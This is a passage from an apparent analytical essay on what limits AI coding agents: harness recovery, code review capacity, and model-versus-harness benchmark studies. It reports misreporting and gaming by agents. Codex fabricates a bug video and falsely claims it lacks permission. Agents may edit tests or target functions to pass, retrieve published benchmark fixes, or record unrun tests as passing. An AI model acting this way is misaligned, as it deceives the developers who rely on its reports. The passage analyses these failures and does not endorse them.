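Jarmak also proposes to test recovery by deliberately killing the agent at five points, from before the work starts to after the harness saves the completed result. The test checks, among other things, whether the replacement agent recognizes an action that has already happened and avoids repeating it. A crash at a random moment would rarely fall in the short gap between an action and its record, so the tester has to time one to happen there.

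Idempotency doesn't make an action right. Deleting the production orders table is idempotent too.

The example only partly supports the execution view. The crash is an execution failure, but a script that can't be restarted safely has a fault in its code, and a more careful model might have written the second version from the start. The harness could also have prevented the damage by recording finished batches in the same transaction as the changes and blocking any repeats. Still, the execution side is right that an ordinary test would miss the problem. Both scripts convert every amount correctly if nothing interrupts them, so a reviewer who ran either one once on a copy of the database would see correct results.

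### Runs that outlast one session

A job that takes many hours may span several context windows, sessions and perhaps machines. One simple way to connect them is a progress file, in which the agent notes what it has finished, what remains and what it has tried without success. The next session begins by reading the file. The handbook's glossary uses the term "handoff" for compact state like this, prepared for another session or agent. At the shop, the file might contain "staging only" and "batches 1 to 23 done", and both notes would survive compaction and a crash.

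The file can be wrong because the model writes it about its own work. If one session records that the refund test passes but never ran the test, the next session starts from a false premise. Jarmak's scheme for tracking agent work guards against this by letting a worker's own report mark a result only as ready for checking. The work counts as complete only when something other than the worker has observed the evidence.

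Version control gives a more reliable record of the code. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project's files with a short message. If the agent commits after each step that passes the tests, a new session can read the list of commits and return to the last good one. Including the progress file in each commit keeps the notes consistent with the code. According to Liu and colleagues, the primary safety mechanism of Aider, an open-source coding agent, is undoing changes through the version-control system Git. But undoing a commit doesn't reverse changes to a database or recall an email the agent has sent.

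Durable workflow engines, such as Temporal, cover more than files. They run multi-step jobs and save the result of each finished step. After a crash, the engine goes through the job from the beginning but uses the saved results instead of repeating the finished steps. For an agent, the saved results have to include the model's responses. If the engine called the model again, it might get a different plan from the one the agent had partly carried out. But the saved results don't show whether a step that was under way when the crash happened took effect. The engine will normally run that step again, so the step still needs to be idempotent.

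Some designs also separate the parts of the agent so that they don't all fail together. If the conversation, the harness and the sandbox share one machine, a single crash can destroy all three. Liu and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of its Managed Agents service, in which each of these parts "could fail or be replaced independently". If the sandbox fails, the harness can treat this as a failed tool call and start another sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one can load the stored session. Files that existed only in the failed sandbox are still lost, which is another reason to commit often. OpenHands, an open-source agent, builds its conversation on a persistent log of events, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses.

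Replacing a worker causes a problem if the old one later resumes. Suppose the developer's laptop goes to sleep during batch 24, a second agent takes over, and then the laptop wakes and the first agent continues. Both agents are acting correctly given the information they have. Jarmak proposes numbering each assignment and having the database, or whatever else the agents are changing, reject any write with an old number. The new agent's writes must still pass the normal checks, because having the current number doesn't make them correct.

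Most of these methods come from distributed systems, the branch of computing that deals with programs spread over several unreliable machines. They don't depend on a better model, so engineers can start on this work today, which makes the execution view attractive to them. But that isn't evidence of how often interrupted or repeated actions spoil an agent's work. Jarmak titles one section of the monograph "Engineering controls can precede prevalence evidence". That is a sensible rule for failures that could ruin a business, because nobody should wait to count them before acting, but we would need the prevalence evidence to call execution the bottleneck.

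### What the share of code can show

Another kind of evidence seems to come from the often repeated figure that about 98% of Claude Code's source is infrastructure and less than 2% is AI decision logic. The argument is that if Anthropic's engineers put nearly everything into the system around the model, that system must be the hard part.

In March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had accidentally exposed around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, and the company confirmed that "some internal source code" had leaked. Liu and colleagues worked from a copy with about 512,000 lines. In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, they credit the estimate of 1.6% decision logic and 98.4% infrastructure to "community analysis" rather than presenting it as their own count. They sort their evidence into official documentation, claims checked against named files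 in the code, and reconstructions. They place community analysis in the last group and say that such claims need hedging.

Some accounts of the study omit the qualifier that the 1.6% figure is a community estimate. The summary on the research group's own repository page, VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, states that "only 1.6%" of the codebase is AI decision logic. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a later paper, reports that the study "found" the figure. But Greyling kept the words "by one community estimate" in *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI*, even though he sees the study as confirming what he had long argued.

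The paper also doesn't define AI decision logic precisely enough for anyone to repeat the count. At 1.6%, that logic would be about 8,200 lines. *Mapping Claude Code*, a blog post by James' Growth Diary and a weak source, gives about 5% for code that directly calls the model, which would be about 25,600 lines. Both figures may be right if they measure different things. Claude Code uses a model to summarize long histories and to judge whether some actions are risky, and one person could count that code as AI while another counted it as infrastructure.

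Some of the infrastructure isn't there to make execution reliable. According to the same blog post, the largest file in the codebase has about 25,000 lines and helps lay out the screen. It would be about three times as long as all the decision logic in the 1.6% estimate. It may make the agent pleasant to use, but it doesn't prevent execution errors such as running a migration twice.

Even an exact count of lines of code would not identify the limit, because it would leave out the model, whose abilities come from training and are stored in learned parameters on Anthropic's servers. Ozaki argues in *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent*, a commentary on the study, that the ratio counts lines without measuring their value, and that the same harness would fail with a weaker model. Five hundred lines may handle an error that occurs once in a thousand runs, while changing the one line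 that names the model may change the result of every run. The share of code shows where engineers had to write software. Finding what limits results requires changing either the model or the harness while holding the other fixed.

The people who built Claude Code didn't treat the model as a minor part either. Sid Bidasaria, an early engineer on the project, told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that the team mostly made quick prototypes and built "products that showcase how strong the underlying model is".

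Liu and colleagues have a better argument than the ratio. They expect the harness to become the main difference between products as the leading models become equally good at coding. This may well be true, but it would only explain why one agent beat another. All of the agents might still fail on the same hard design problems because of the model.

Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness in the comparison by Barbaste and colleagues, further weakens the code-share argument. It has about 100 lines, and its developers report results on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger. The results are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so they can't support a ranking, but they suggest that fixing a well-described issue doesn't require a large harness. Barbaste and colleagues find that the larger systems add other features, including safety controls,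 recovery and cost control.

SWE-bench Verified hardly tests those things. Its tasks are short and run in disposable environments, so a crashed run can simply be repeated. Mini-SWE-Agent keeps its whole history in the prompt, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. That is enough for a refund patch, which the developer can throw away and request again, but it is poorly suited to a migration on 40,000 live orders.

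## The case that checking and review are the limit

Suppose the online shop gave its agent a better model and a more reliable harness. The developer would find more finished changes each morning, but somebody would still have to decide which to accept. People who see review capacity as the limit think agents on many software teams already produce more than people can specify, understand and verify, so better code or more reliable execution would add little to the software that reaches users. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that the hard part of engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it.

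Judging a finished change is only part of the work. Somebody has to specify it beforehand, and somebody has to understand it well enough to repair it later. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the example of the company A Place for Mom, where a team working with agents produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 of them. One of its engineers, Austin Brown, uses the term "comprehension debt" for what this leaves behind. Work that used to take an engineer two days can now go out in two hours, but the same engineer may not know the code well enough to fix it when it breaks in the middle of the night. (The article promotes a conference at which Brown is a speaker.)

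### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after they began using AI tools. To account for other trends, it also tracks colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

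By April 2026 the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The tools account for only part of that increase, since the main estimate of their effect is 1.46 times. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
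| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Company's total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment grew by a factor of roughly 3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7. Because 1.5 times as many people shared the work, each of them commented on only about 10% more than before. This agrees with a direct count by He and colleagues, in which the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but these results suggest that people's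 capacity for detailed review hardly grew while the work tripled.

Yet the company merged more than twice as many pull requests per engineer despite the shortage of attention. The earlier arithmetic for the shop counted only changes that someone had examined, but this company replaced some human review with automated review. The shortage therefore limited how much people checked much more than how much they shipped.

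It is unclear whether quality at the company fell as a result. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss incidents and gradual damage to maintainability. If no damage ever appears, much of the old human review was unnecessary, and review capacity was less of a limit than it seemed.

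Other records show people reviewing less, though not always because AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that work on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI authorship had a review rate typically 8.1 percentage points lower than the others, but the gap vanished after the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so review may depend more on who submits a change than on whether AI wrote it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, though some of these changes may have been too trivial to need it.

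### More code, but how much more software?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how far increases in coding carry through to finished software. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Together, the three generations raised commits by 180%, but releases, the versions packaged for users, rose by only 30%. This slightly exaggerates the gap because the release figure excludes agents that work alone, for which there is no estimate. Without those agents, the increase in commits is 140%.

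Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, in nearly fixed proportions. With their fitted values and human effort held constant, the standard form of such a model is

Y = (0.75 × X^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where X is the multiple by which the input from the previous stage grows and Y is the multiple by which the stage's own output grows. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula then predicts 1.54 times as many files touched, and the measured figure was 1.51. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by no more than 59%.

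This fits the idea of a human bottleneck, but it is weaker evidence that the bottleneck is review. The paper infers the bottleneck from the pattern of shrinking gains, without timing any reviews. For agents that work alongside a developer, much of the shrinkage happens before a pull request exists. Lines of code rose by 741%, files touched by 187%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The developer may be checking and discarding code at those early stages, or the agent may write long-winded code. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since a project that publishes a version every month will keep that schedule even if each version contains twice as much.

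The limit may even be a lack of demand for new apps, which more code reviewers wouldn't fix. The number of new iPhone apps at least doubled to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat.

TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a study that measured review more directly. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University used data from Jellyfish, a platform that tracks engineering work, on more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they worked out when each company adopted AI tools, then compared changes before and after across companies that adopted them at different times. After adopting agents, companies produced 23% more pull requests, and the average time from submission to merging rose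 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The rate at which teams closed tickets for tasks and complete features didn't change significantly.

The average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. If a company had 1.23 times as many pull requests and each stayed open 1.49 times as long, it would have about 1.83 times as many open at any moment. That backlog would look like a bottleneck to a developer who opens the review page.

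But a longer wait doesn't by itself explain why teams closed no more tickets. If every change takes three and a half days longer, delivery slips once by that amount, and after that the extra changes should come out as fast as they go in. Review would hold output down only if the queue kept growing or reviewing took people away from other work. The second is plausible, since the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. The extra pull requests also may not have been work that closes tickets. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the paper, adds other explanations, including time spent gathering requirements, caution about using AI on important features, and a delay before the benefits appear. The change in tickets closed wasn't statistically significant, but there may still have been a modest increase that the data were too noisy to reveal.

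An analysis that Jellyfish did with OpenAI seems to point the other way. Going from no AI adoption to full adoption was associated with a drop in median cycle time from 16.7 hours to 12.7. Ordinary changes may be moving faster while difficult ones wait longer. Both results could be true if most pull requests go through within a day and a minority sit for weeks, because long waits raise an average far more than a median.

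### Why an agent can't vouch for its own work

It is difficult to hand the checking over to the agent, as Luu's experience with the fabricated video of a bug shows. Codex first named a commit from outside the period in which the bug could have appeared, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, then a plausible one. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove its theory, it said it had written a test that confirmed the answer. He then asked for a video from the team's normal test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered to record one in a different set-up. Luu discovered the fabrication only when he tried to reproduce the bug by hand.

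Luu kept asking for stronger evidence, but the agent wrote the test, built the environment and recorded the video, so it controlled everything the evidence depended on. To find out whether the answer was right, Luu had to do part of the job himself. If every claim by an agent had to be checked this way, delegating would soon stop saving time.

Checks can also fail when an agent fabricates nothing, because the tests it writes tend to miss the same things it missed in the code. Suppose 10% of changes are wrong, and tests written by someone who understands the requirements catch 80% of those. Then 2% of all changes are wrong and undetected. Now suppose the agent writes the tests, and half of the wrong changes come from misunderstandings that are repeated in its tests. The tests catch none of that half and 80% of the other half, so undetected errors rise to 6% of all changes, with 5% from the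 misunderstandings and 1% from other mistakes. More tests based on the same misunderstandings can reduce only the 1%.

Checks by other agents help with some tasks. Luu finds that having independent agents repeatedly check an alleged bug substantially reduces false alarms, and that this works even better when the agents have different instructions, such as to take a contrarian view. False alarms are relatively easy to catch, though, because the agents have a specific claim to try to reproduce, which they don't have when a requirement is missing.

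### Checks that don't rely on the agent's account

The developer at the shop could have caught the faulty refund patch with a test like this, written before the agent started:

```python
def test_refund_equals_payment():
    for _ in range(1000):
        order = Order(
            prices=[random.randint(100, 10_000) for _ in range(3)],
            discount=random.randint(0, 50))
        assert refund(order) == amount_paid(order)
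```

The last line is an executable specification, meaning a requirement that a computer can check. It states the shop's previously unwritten rule that a refund equals what the customer paid. The test tries a thousand random orders instead of one that somebody thought of. About a third of discounted three-item orders would reveal the one-cent error, so the faulty patch would almost certainly fail. The developer can reuse the test on every later change to refunds without rereading the code.

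An agent could still satisfy the rule by changing `amount_paid` to match the faulty refund, which would change the price customers pay at checkout, or by editing the test. The harness should therefore block changes to both during this task. Somebody also has to think of each rule, such as who may request a refund, so executable specifications mostly move the human work to before the agent starts, when a few lines can apply to many changes.

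Luu's former employer, the processor company Centaur, relied heavily on this approach. About a thousand machines generated and ran random tests around the clock, and when a test exposed a bug, the engineers generally kept that test permanently. They wrote almost no tests by hand and didn't review code by default. Luu says the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. But Centaur had about as many test engineers as designers, roughly 20 of each, and Luu estimates that testing took 55% of their combined effort.

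Luu says that testing methods from processor design also work for ordinary software. When critics disagree, he replies that he has since tried the methods on every kind of software people have suggested to him, and they worked each time. This is one engineer's testimony, but other programmers who tried random testing on his advice also found bugs quickly. Agents can also write the test generators. On most projects, the generators they write find real bugs within minutes but miss basic cases unless a person directs the agents. The technique therefore increases review capacity but still requires someone who knows what to test.

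Small changes also make review easier, because a reviewer can keep all of a 30-line change in mind and can undo it without losing much else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, and suggests narrower scope as a possible reason. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, AI-authored pull requests after the mandate were larger than the others, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41. Splitting work into smaller changes also doesn't reduce the total amount of code that somebody must understand, and a poor design may only be visible when the changes are viewed together.

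### What better code or safer actions would change

People who blame code quality can reply that trustworthy code would need less review. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton also think much of the bottleneck could shrink if AI-generated code improves, although their data don't yet show this happening. People who blame execution can reply that if a harness keeps actions contained and reversible, a team can accept more changes first and check them afterwards, for example by releasing each change to a few users and watching for errors.

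A simple calculation shows what these replies have in common. Let p be the chance that a change is faulty, d the share of faults that a review catches, L the loss from a fault that gets through, and c the cost of the review. Reviewing the change pays for itself when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a review costs $50 of a developer's time and catches 70% of faults. If a typical fault costs $2,000, review is worthwhile when more than 3.6% of changes are faulty. For payment code, where a fault might cost $100,000, the threshold is 0.07%. Better code makes faults less likely, and containment lowers the cost of each fault, so either one reduces the number of changes worth reviewing.

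Neither reply removes the need for checking. A model that cut the share of faulty changes from 10% to 3% would let the shop stop reviewing ordinary changes, but not payment code. The shop would also have to check a sample to learn that the figure was 3%. Containment does little about faults that nobody notices, and mistakes often become harder to reverse with time. AAIF describes a case in which one agent adds an outside software package, another builds on it, and a third deploys the result before any person understands what has entered the system. Removing the package then means redoing the later work too.

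The calculation also counts only faults. The best argument for the view that review is the limit is that reviewing code keeps somebody informed about how a system works. If the shop's refund code were flawless but nobody there understood it, the staff would struggle to specify how to update it when the tax rules changed, and improving p or L would not help them.

### Telling a separate limit from a symptom

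If review is slow mainly because the code is bad, reviewers should be sending more of it back. According to Infobae, Chen and Stratton found that the share of pull requests returned for changes almost doubled. But He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests went through no more rounds of review than others by the same author in the same month. The AI-authored ones still took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, after allowing for size, which looks more like reviewers lacking time or struggling to understand the code than like bad code. The two studies make different comparisons, so both may be right about the places they measured.

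An experiment could separate the explanations by adding patches that experts have confirmed are sound to an ordinary review queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers spend as long on those patches as on the rest, better code alone won't shorten the queue, at least until reviewers have reason to trust the code. METR's reviewers judged some already merged human patches for a related purpose.

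A company could also keep its agents as they are and give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams. If those teams close more tickets, review was holding them back. If their pull requests merge sooner but they close no more tickets, the limit is somewhere else, perhaps in deciding what to build.

It is hard to tell from company records how much a better model helps when the reviewers stay the same. Three new models came out during the period that He and colleagues studied, but AI use rose steeply around each release. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to affect output as much as the real ones.

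The most useful evidence would show what happens to changes that nobody read. A company could randomly assign similar changes to human review or to automated checks alone, then count the incidents each group causes over the next year or two. Random assignment matters because teams tend to skip review for changes they already consider safe. If the unread changes caused no more incidents than the reviewed ones, the missing reviews were mostly unnecessary. If they caused more, and a careful reader would have caught the faults, part of the extra output came from accepting worse work.

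## Does the model or the harness change results more?

In 2026, several research groups compared agents by changing either the model or the harness and keeping the other fixed. Their results seem contradictory at first.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model, provided the models are about equally strong. The paper collects public results in which the same model's score changes greatly with the harness. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for repairing code repositories, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

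Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and no harness led consistently. On the larger of their two sets of coding tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, attribute 32% of the variance in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness.

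These findings are compatible. An unsuitable or badly connected harness can waste most of a model's ability. But switching between harnesses that work properly has little effect on benchmark results, which change a lot when a strong model replaces a weak one.

### The rerun as a yardstick

If an agent passes 20 of 45 tasks in one harness and 23 in another, the second harness may be better, or the difference may be due to chance. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Most comparisons of harnesses run each combination only once, so a gain of that size could be chance.

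Liu and Han therefore reran some of their combinations unchanged to see whether switching the harness changed the results more than a rerun did. They split the usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest and the other 447, and could score 445 of the latter. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the rest. A task "flips" if the agent passes it in one run and fails it in another.

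| What changed between two runs | Hard tasks that flipped (median) | Similarity of the files edited |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

The last column shows the number of files that both runs edited divided by the number that either edited, so a score of 1 means both runs edited the same files. A model mostly changed the same files whichever harness it used, even though the three harnesses give it quite different tools.

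Liu and Han also looked for tasks on which one harness reliably does better. With two of the models, they found 12 cases in which one harness in a pair solved a task and the other failed it in both rounds. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of these cases, and the successful harness changed in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce.

Counting flips can miss a clear improvement, though. If an agent passes a task half the time, two runs in the same harness will give different results half the time. If a new harness raised the pass rate to 70%, a run in the old harness and a run in the new one would still give different results 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7).

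The pass rates on the larger set are better evidence. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the 90% interval excludes an average difference of more than 2 points. The results were this close even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call to the model, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

A small set of tasks can't show much about a single model. Two runs on the 45 hard tasks disagree on about six. If all six favour the same harness, the chance of so lopsided a result from luck alone is

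2 × (1/2)^6 ≈ 3%,

which only just passes the usual 5% threshold for significance. If five favour one harness and one favours the other, the chance of a split at least that uneven is 22%. Liu and Han calculate that a real difference of 13 points on 45 tasks would be detectable only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a test would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

A single run can mislead, even on a large set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that a team with only that run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

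### Why some comparisons find enormous gaps

Random variation between runs can't explain a fall from 68% to 34%. More likely, only one of the two harnesses suits the task. A general-purpose harness may lack a good way to search a repository or edit a file, so the model has to spend its effort working around the tools.

The adapter, the code that hands a benchmark task to the harness and collects the finished patch, can matter just as much. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of the test images before two of their three harnesses would install on them. Otherwise, tasks that failed because of missing system software would have counted as unsolved coding tasks.

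People who see execution as the limit could fairly cite such cases as evidence, since a company can also connect an agent badly to its own repositories. But integrating the agent carefully once would fix most of the problem. The 54-point gap between the two adapters doesn't suggest that improving a well-connected harness would bring similar gains.

A harness with a web tool could also beat one without it just because its agent can look up the answer. In early runs with the network open, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen agents had looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. The agents passed 96% of the attempts in which they retrieved the fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. Liu and Han discarded those results and cut off the network.

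Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which avoids many of these problems. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness had wordy tool descriptions, no retries and no compression of the history. The improved one compressed the history and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

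| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In the table, changing the harness affects results more than changing the model. The variance along a row, where only the harness changes, averages 18.5 squared percentage points, while the variance down a column, where only the model changes, averages 2.4. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this 7.8-to-1 ratio holds elsewhere.

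The models scored so close together because Zhang and colleagues picked three that were near one another on a coding leaderboard. Chance alone could produce most of the variance of 2.4. If the models were equally good and a rerun changed the result on 13% of the tasks, as it did on Liu and Han's hard set, the scores of two runs over 100 tasks would differ with a variance of 13. Each run would have a variance of 6.5, and an average of two runs would have 3.25. With only three models, the formula Zhang and colleagues use would give two thirds of that on average, or about 2.2. So the experiment hardly shows any difference between the models, and the ratio could take almost any value because its denominator is mostly noise.

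The harness effect in the table is too large to be noise. Moving from the minimal harness to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and each of the others by 8.5. But the minimal harness was deliberately poor, and every agent had to finish within 50 steps. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, and in most of the combinations they give figures for, agents took well over 50 on the hard tasks. Under a tight limit, a harness that wastes steps will fail tasks it would otherwise have finished.

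Liu and Han show how strongly a token limit can affect a comparison of harnesses. In one set of runs, their three harnesses passed between 82.7% and 82.9% of tasks. The researchers then rescored the same runs, counting any attempt in which the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. Claude Code's pass rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%.

The answer also depends on which models are compared. In Claude Code, Liu and Han's weakest model passed 10 or 11 of the 45 hard tasks and their strongest passed 36 or 37, a gap of more than 50 points. The largest gap between two harnesses on any one model was 14 points. But Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, were only about one task apart. A team choosing between a small open model and a leading one should therefore focus mostly on the model, while a team choosing between neighbouring versions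 of a leading model may gain as much by fixing a fault in its harness.

### What a share of 0.3% means

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of their benchmark. The variance shares they report make both the model and the harness look unimportant.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
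| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Each attempt counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The agents passed about 94% of attempts overall, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.057. The three models averaged 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, and the variance of those averages is about 0.0015. That is 2.6% of the variance of a single outcome, close to the published share for the model. This small share corresponds to a gap of almost 9 percentage points between the best and worst models.

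By the same calculation, the harness accounts for about 0.7% of the variance in outcomes in Zhang and colleagues' table, even though the average score is 10 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one. Almost any effect looks tiny as a share of this variance, because single attempts vary so much. Much of the apparent conflict between "7.8 times as much" and "0.3%" comes from using different denominators.

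The task, the model and the harness leave 65% of the variance unexplained. Dan and colleagues describe this remainder as variation by task and run. Because they count only one attempt per combination, it mixes luck with cases where a task suits a particular model or harness.

In these data, the model explains about nine times as much of the variation in results as the harness does. Without Inkling, the ratio drops to about two to one and both effects almost disappear. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solve 96 to 98% of the tasks, so no harness could add more than a few points. Inkling has more room to improve and is the only one of the three models with a large gap between harnesses.

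### A cut-off response that looks like weak code

A harness can have almost no effect on average and still lower one model's score substantially. On the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Anyone who saw only the OpenCode score would probably underestimate the model.

The run logs suggest another cause. OpenCode limited each model response to 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B sometimes hit that limit while reasoning, before it had called a tool. OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, so the run ended. This happened in 34 attempts, of which 33 failed, and in 32 of the 34 the agent had not changed any files. The benchmark does not distinguish these failures from those caused by a bad patch.

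Claude Code's limit cut off the model more often, in 52 attempts, but the harness nearly always prompted it to continue. Those attempts passed 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest. In mini-SWE-agent, the model never wrote a response long enough to reach the limit. So the fault occurs only when the model thinks at great length and the harness doesn't handle the interruption.

This counts here as an execution failure because the run stopped before the agent had produced any code to judge. It probably doesn't explain all of OpenCode's deficit. When Liu and Han exclude tasks on which either harness hit a limit or lost a run to an infrastructure fault, OpenCode still trails Claude Code by 3.4 points, down from 7.9, and mini-SWE-agent by 4.6, down from 9.2.

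Two repairs were also tested. On the tasks where OpenCode had hit the limit, quadrupling the limit raised the number of passes from 86 to 99 out of 146. With Claude Code's instruction to continue, the pass rate on a similar group of tasks went from 58.5% to 63.4%. Neither gain is statistically significant. Many of the tasks had passed on a second attempt without any repair, because the model often didn't run on as long the next time. The cut-off is the best available explanation for much of the deficit, but these experiments don't prove it.

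OpenCode is not always the worse harness, since with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs. On the larger set, its lead with that model was less than 2 points.

Dan and colleagues found a smaller fault of the same kind. Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript programs, than the grader used. In 13 of 5,778 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grader crashed on it. Those attempts count as failures.

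Some runs that a harness ends would probably have failed anyway. mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, so with Qwen3.8-27B it overflowed the context window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. At least one of the other two harnesses passed 3 of those tasks, but both failed the other 8, so the overflow seems to have made no difference to the result on those 8.

### Which parts of a harness help which models

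Comparing whole harnesses can't show which part changed the results, because the harnesses differ in so many ways. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness whose parts they could change one at a time. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They tried 176 settings in total, covering five ways of managing the context, four context window sizes, and separate tests of planning and tools.

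Context management helped most when the context window was small. With a window of 32,000 tokens, it raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points compared with no management. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 points. Without management, 79% of runs overflowed the smallest window and 9% overflowed the largest, while managed runs never did. In the smallest window, the largest Nemotron model solved 6.4% of tasks without management, fewer than the smallest Nemotron model solved with it.

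That is strong evidence that a harness can prevent a model from using its full ability. It also shows why good harnesses tend to score alike on these benchmarks, since most runs fit comfortably in a large context window. A job lasting days could fill even a very large window, and then the choice of method might matter again.

The method of shortening the context made little difference to accuracy. The cheapest method on average was to remove old tool outputs first and summarize the conversation only if that wasn't enough. Claude Code uses a similar order. Fan and colleagues also let the agent retrieve outputs that the harness had removed. This feature didn't improve results, and in more than half of the settings that included it, no agent used it.

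For planning, the harness stored a list of steps and showed it to the model again on every turn. For tools, Fan and colleagues compared a plain command line with a full set of separate tools for reading, searching and editing. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified and the average cost per task, all with the largest context window.

| Model | Planning and full tools | No planning | Command line only |
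|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

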